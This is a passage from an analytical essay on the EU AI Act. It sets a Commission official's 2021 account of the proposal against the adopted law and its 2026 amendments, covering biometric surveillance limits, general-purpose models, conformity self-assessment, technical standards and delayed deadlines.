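That list includes terrorism. A court or an independent authority would normally have to authorise each use in advance, though in an emergency the police could start first and request authorisation afterwards. The ban would remain complete in any member state that did not pass a law permitting such use.

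Many uses fell outside the ban. Police could search recorded footage the next day, and a shop could scan its customers' faces, as far as data protection law allowed. Orssich states on her slides that the Commission planned no additional rules for these uses. The systems themselves, though, would be classed as high-risk and subject to an outside assessment before sale, fuller logging and a "four eyes" rule requiring two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

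Civil society groups were already campaigning for a ban on biometric mass surveillance when the proposal came out. In a joint opinion of 18 June 2021, the day after the Berlin interview, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people's faces, voices, gait and other features in public spaces. Commission officials had considered a complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces but rejected it because it would also prevent its use in justified cases, such as an imminent terrorist attack.

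The two sides disagree about when the harm begins. Strict conditions on each search are a reasonable answer if the harm begins when the police misuse a match, but the critics think it begins earlier. The system must scan everyone who walks past to find one suspect, and a city needs the cameras, software and databases already in place for the permitted cases. Rules on use do least to address this worry, because the equipment is the same for a permitted search and a forbidden one. I find the critics more persuasive, although their solution would mean giving up some searches that most people would probably support.

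The legislators kept the same structure in 2024. Patricia García Majado, a legal researcher at the University of Oviedo, writes in the volume from Raue and colleagues that this part of Article 5 looks less like a prohibition than a detailed set of guarantees for using such systems. She also notes that the Commission's draft exempted only military AI, and that the Council had defence and national security added to the exemption. She fears that governments could use national security as a pretext for practices the Act otherwise forbids.

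### Models with no single purpose

Sorting AI by its intended purpose works only if the AI has one. A large language model can write a poem, rank job applicants or answer a medical question, and its developer may not have any particular use in mind. Such models already existed in April 2021, as OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier.

The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, so a company that built a recruitment tool on somebody else's model would probably have been responsible for the whole system, including training data it had never seen, while the model's developer might have had no obligations. The Commission could not have solved this by updating the annex, because it could add only uses of AI in eight areas, not general-purpose models.

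Smuha and Yeung describe how the other institutions filled the gap. The Council included modest provisions in its position of December 2022, when ChatGPT had just become popular. Parliament went further in June 2023 and called for risk assessments and transparency duties. Orssich's chapter in the volume from Raue and colleagues sets out the result, which has two levels:

1. All general-purpose models carry "light-touch" transparency obligations. Their developers must, for instance, give companies that build on a model the information they need to meet their own duties.
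2. Very capable and influential models carry additional obligations to manage risk. Developers must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any risks on a scale that could affect society as a whole.

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the second level if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, whatever the model's purpose. Three years after Orssich explained that the Commission would regulate uses, the EU had therefore also regulated one kind of technology directly. The Act still regulates uses as well, so anyone who turns a model into recruitment software must meet the rules for recruitment software.

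### Mahler's criticism of the risk-based approach

Tobias Mahler, a law professor at the University of Oslo, argues in the same volume from Raue and colleagues that the Act does take risk into account, but not through one coherent method. He finds that the legal text makes only two distinctions based on risk, one between high-risk and other systems and one between general-purpose models with and without "systemic" risk. "Unacceptable", "limited" and "minimal" risk are labels from the pyramid that officials use to explain the Act, not formal categories in it. That pyramid may draw on a similar one from Germany's Data Ethics Commission.

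He suggests that one could draw such a pyramid for traffic, with tanks, which are banned from civilian use, at the top, followed by cars, electric scooters and bicycles. The pyramid would be helpful, but people would draw it without calculating the risk of a bicycle.

Mahler's more serious objection is to how the legislators chose the entries on the high-risk list. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An engineer can estimate this for a surgical robot from past failures, but the probability and severity of a violation of dignity or equality are much harder to estimate, and Mahler found no quantified estimates behind the list. He concludes that it reflects political negotiation and value judgements, which he considers legitimate, but that this falls short of the "clearly defined" approach promised in the Act's preamble.

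Orssich could fairly reply that no common scale exists for comparing a faulty robot with a biased exam, and that the categories were meant to keep duties proportionate. Mahler accepts that purpose. His criticism matters more for the annex, because to add a use, the Commission had to show that it was at least as risky as those already listed, and nobody had measured how risky those were.

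## Choosing how to check compliance: one assessment before sale

The Commission took its method of checking high-risk systems from product law. Orssich again used the example of cars, which must pass a conformity assessment before anyone can sell them. "And the same should happen to AI," she said, according to the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung transcript. The provider, the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, would complete the assessment once and could then sell the system in every member state.

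### A recruitment system from design to sale

Recruitment, one of Orssich's examples of high-risk AI, also appears in the European Commission's *AI Act*, a web page on the finished law, in the form of CV-sorting software. Under the proposal, a company that wanted to sell such software would have had to take these steps:

1. Set up a risk management process. The company works out what could go wrong, such as the software marking down people who took parental leave, reduces those risks and keeps the analysis up to date.
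2. Use relevant and representative data for training and testing. Software that learns from the past decisions of employers who preferred men will probably prefer men too. To test for ethnic bias, the company needs data on ethnicity, which the GDPR normally forbids it to process, so the proposal made an exception.
3. Document how it built the system, and design the software to keep logs, so that an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.
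4. Give the employer instructions that explain what the software is for, how accurate it is and when it is unreliable.
5. Make human oversight possible. For recruitment, Orssich described this as somebody looking at the result at the end and checking it. She added that the right form depends on the system, since a person needs at least 10 to 15 seconds to take over a self-driving car.
6. Make the software accurate, robust and secure, so that, for instance, applicants cannot reach the top by hiding keywords in white text.
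7. Assess whether the system meets all these requirements, sign a declaration that it does, and add the CE mark found on toys and electrical goods.
8. Register the system in an EU database.

A company could complete some of these steps without achieving much. A recruiter who receives 500 ranked CVs may read only the top 20 and miss a good applicant whom the software wrongly put at the bottom. In her introduction to the volume from Raue and colleagues, von Ungern-Sternberg reports that legal scholars have similar doubts about the adopted Act. Lea Ossmann-Magiera and Lisa Markschies consider the duty on data crucial but are unsure how far it can solve the problem of biased data. Tristan Radtke concludes that human oversight will work only if people have effective tools for it.

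### The comparison with the GDPR

Lorenz asked what the Commission had learned from the GDPR. He said that data protection authorities had huge caseloads and that many people thought large platforms found it easier to comply than small European firms did. Orssich said she could not discuss the GDPR, but that the Commission was trying a different approach.

Orssich asked the audience to imagine face recognition on the streets of all German cities. Under the GDPR, she said, every deployment needs its own data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data the system uses, and some also need approval from the data protection authority. Under the proposal, the system would need only one conformity assessment for the whole European market, so she said the new law should be "much slimmer than GDPR".

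A single assessment before sale would not have replaced the assessments under the GDPR, because the proposal left that law in force and complemented it, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*. If 20 cities bought the system and each assessed its own use, there would be 21 assessments, including the conformity assessment. That one assessment is still less work than a new one for every customer, and the proposal told users to draw on the provider's instructions for their data protection assessments, which might have saved the cities some work. Orssich also overstated the contrast, since the GDPR allows one assessment to cover a set of similar operations with similar risks.

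Her example is also the case where "that's it" is least accurate, because the proposal normally required separate permission each time the police used live face recognition. The proposal would not have created "one big administration covering the whole of Europe", as she put it. According to a European Parliament summary, national authorities would supervise the market. Providers would also have to monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents.

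Parliament and Council later moved the law closer to the GDPR's approach. The 2024 Act requires public bodies and some private organisations to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. A city that buys recruitment software for its own staff must therefore make this assessment, while an ordinary private employer need not. An amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), reduced duplication by letting organisations that must make the assessment reuse parts of their data protection assessment.

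### Who carries out the assessment

In Berlin, Orssich referred to "the authorities, which do the conformity assessment". This was wrong for recruitment software, because Article 43 of the proposal had the providers of most stand-alone systems assess themselves. She had been more precise on her Vienna slides nine days earlier, where she mentioned third-party assessment only for regulated products and remote biometric identification.

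Public authorities had a role in a few cases. Financial supervisors would check banks' credit-scoring systems as part of their normal supervision, and an authority would assess biometric systems meant for the police or immigration services. Notified bodies would assess other biometric systems. These are organisations, often private testing companies, that a member state has approved for the task. But a provider that had followed harmonised standards in full could choose to do this assessment itself.

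The adopted Act kept self-assessment. Under the procedure, available in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider makes three checks, and nobody else has to approve the result. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's rules. It examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system meets the requirements. It also verifies that its design process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

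The Commission defended this choice in the preamble to the proposal, saying that professional certifiers had more experience with product safety and that stand-alone systems posed different risks. An engineer who tests lifts may not know how to detect discrimination in hiring. The Commission therefore wanted to limit outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" and kept the power to extend it. It had not done so by July 2026, and the European Parliament and Council noted that biometric systems were the only stand-alone ones that could require an outside assessor.

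A provider that assesses its own product has a financial interest in the result. If a company discovers a week before launch that its software ranks older applicants too low, the company alone decides whether the fault is serious enough to delay the sale. An authority can inspect the product later and impose a fine, but Orssich had presented enforcement after the fact as the GDPR's method. The check before sale is therefore much weaker for recruitment software than her car analogy suggests.

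According to the introduction to the volume from Raue and colleagues, David Restrepo Amariles, a law professor at HEC Paris, thinks that self-assessment appears to give companies flexibility but adds to their work and raises doubts about whether enforcement will be consistent and effective. *Artificial intelligence act*, a briefing on the draft, reports that experts and interest groups were asking for stronger enforcement and redress soon after the proposal came out. They were right to concentrate on enforcement, because a company has little reason to assess itself strictly if it does not expect to be inspected.

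However, member states later proved slow to set up the system for approving outside assessors, which supports the Commission on one point. If the law had required an outside assessment of every high-risk system, makers of recruitment software might have had to wait for an assessor even after finishing all the other steps.

### Software that changes after the check

A member of the Berlin audience asked how much sense it made to check software only once, when updates could quickly change its data and abilities. Orssich agreed that there was "a balance to strike". A significant change, including a change of purpose, would require a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after sale, the provider could cover possible developments in the first assessment, so it would not have to repeat the process every week.

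The text of the proposal supports her answer. It required a new assessment after any change that might affect compliance, except changes the provider had planned and assessed in advance. For example, a company could plan for its hiring software to adjust its rankings each month based on which applicants employers invited to interview. The company would not need a new assessment for each adjustment, but it would need one if it began selling the software to select employees for dismissal.

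This works well when someone decides to change the product, but less well when the software changes gradually. Monthly adjustments could each follow the plan and still lead the software to reproduce the prejudices of the recruiters who use it. The required monitoring after sale is meant to catch this, but the provider does the monitoring and also judges whether a change is significant.

### Help for small firms

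Besides slim rules, Orssich offered small firms regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests its system with the regulator "to make it compliant". For instance, a start-up making recruitment software could ask whether its test for bias was good enough before launch, rather than risk a fine afterwards.

Sandboxes can help only the companies that get a place, and a company that leaves one must still complete the conformity assessment. In 2021 the Commission only encouraged member states to create sandboxes. The 2024 Act required at least one in each country by August 2026, but the amending law postponed the deadline by a year.

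The European Parliament and Council also simplified the paperwork. Small and medium-sized firms, and companies slightly above that size, may use a shorter form for the technical documentation. Most small and medium-sized firms may also set up parts of their quality management system in a simpler way, which the Act had allowed only for the very smallest. The simpler system is probably worth more to a start-up than a sandbox, since a new quality management system was by far the largest cost in the 2021 estimates. The savings will depend on guidelines that the Commission has to write.

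### Evidence for people who suspect discrimination

Another questioner asked how people who felt that an automated decision had discriminated against them could prove it. Under EU equality law, once a job applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. But an applicant who knows only that she did not get the job may be unable to show such facts.

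Orssich replied that the normal anti-discrimination rules would apply and that the new law would supply the evidence. After a complaint or an incident, the authorities would have to pass the assessment data, logs and documentation to the equality body or the court. Data protection and consumer authorities would have the same access.

The proposal gave equality bodies and similar authorities access to the documentation but gave courts no matching power, so a judge would have had to rely on national rules of evidence. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

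The way equality bodies get documents now resembles the one Orssich described. Under the 2026 amendments, they ask the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale. If the authority does not have the documents, it must get them from the provider or the employer. This could be slower than asking the company directly, but equality bodies can still do that where other laws allow it.

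Orssich also mentioned a public European database that would offer "a minimum level of transparency". It would list stand-alone systems and their providers, but not the private employers that used them. A rejected applicant could therefore find out that a product existed, but not whether it had ranked her. The 2024 Act does require employers to tell applicants when they use such a system, but legislators postponed that duty, along with others, in 2026.

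### Standards and the promise of easy compliance

At the end of the interview, Lorenz asked how the EU would explain the law to the Biden administration, given its effect on American technology companies. Orssich said technical standards would translate the legal requirements into concrete technical ones, so companies would not have to "look into some abstract wording" and compliance "would be relatively easy". Companies would help write the standards, she said, and the EU wanted to work with the United States on common ones.

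Harmonised standards are voluntary, but a company that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The proposal also allowed the Commission to write its own common specifications if standards were missing or inadequate.

This approach is well established for machinery and toys but harder to apply to discrimination. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications apply for jobs, and the software shortlists 100 of the men and 80 of the women. A standard can specify a comparison of the two rates, 10 per cent and 8 per cent, and the number of applicants needed for a reliable test. It is much harder for a technical committee to decide whether the difference is acceptable. EU law sets no numerical threshold for this. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a rate below four fifths of the highest group's as evidence of a problem, and the software in this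 example would just pass.

Lorenz pointed out that companies had been discussing standards for fairness and transparency at ISO, the international standards organisation, since about 2016, while the European discussion had only just begun. Orssich replied that Europeans had also taken part in the ISO work. She named biometrics, the field she knew best, as one where the standards organisations had "tremendous experience". Biometrics is a favourable example because it is easy to count how often a face recognition system identifies the wrong person, while no comparably simple count shows whether a ranking of job applicants is fair.

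### Late standards and the dates now in force

In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026. They missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management systems, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development. CEN and CENELEC may have been late partly because the request came seven months before the political deal on the Act, so their committees began work on requirements that could still change.

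On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until standards and other aids were ready, with a final date in case they never were (*Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2025). Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which companies can plan for. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply.

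| Rule | Date in the 2024 Act | Date in force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one regulatory sandbox available in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay partly to the late standards and the late creation of national authorities, and concluded that companies faced a heavier burden than expected. This contradicts Orssich's forecast that compliance would be relatively easy, although she had assumed the standards would exist. The law lets a company show in its own way that it meets the requirements, but without the standards it would have had to interpret the abstract wording that she said companies could avoid.

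Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the legislators wasted the opportunity. She calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says that Brussels only gained time, because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. She is largely right that little has changed for recruitment software. The company in the example above must still complete all eight steps, though its deadline is 16 months later and it has less paperwork if it is small. The changes are larger for machinery. The legislators moved it to the group of products, including cars, that the Act does not regulate directly, so the Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the separate law on machinery.

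The postponement also affects systems already on sale. A company that first sells its recruitment software before 2 December 2027 can keep selling the same model after that date without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but software meant for private employers has no final deadline. A company with an older product therefore has a reason to put off improving it, even if the improvement would make it fairer.
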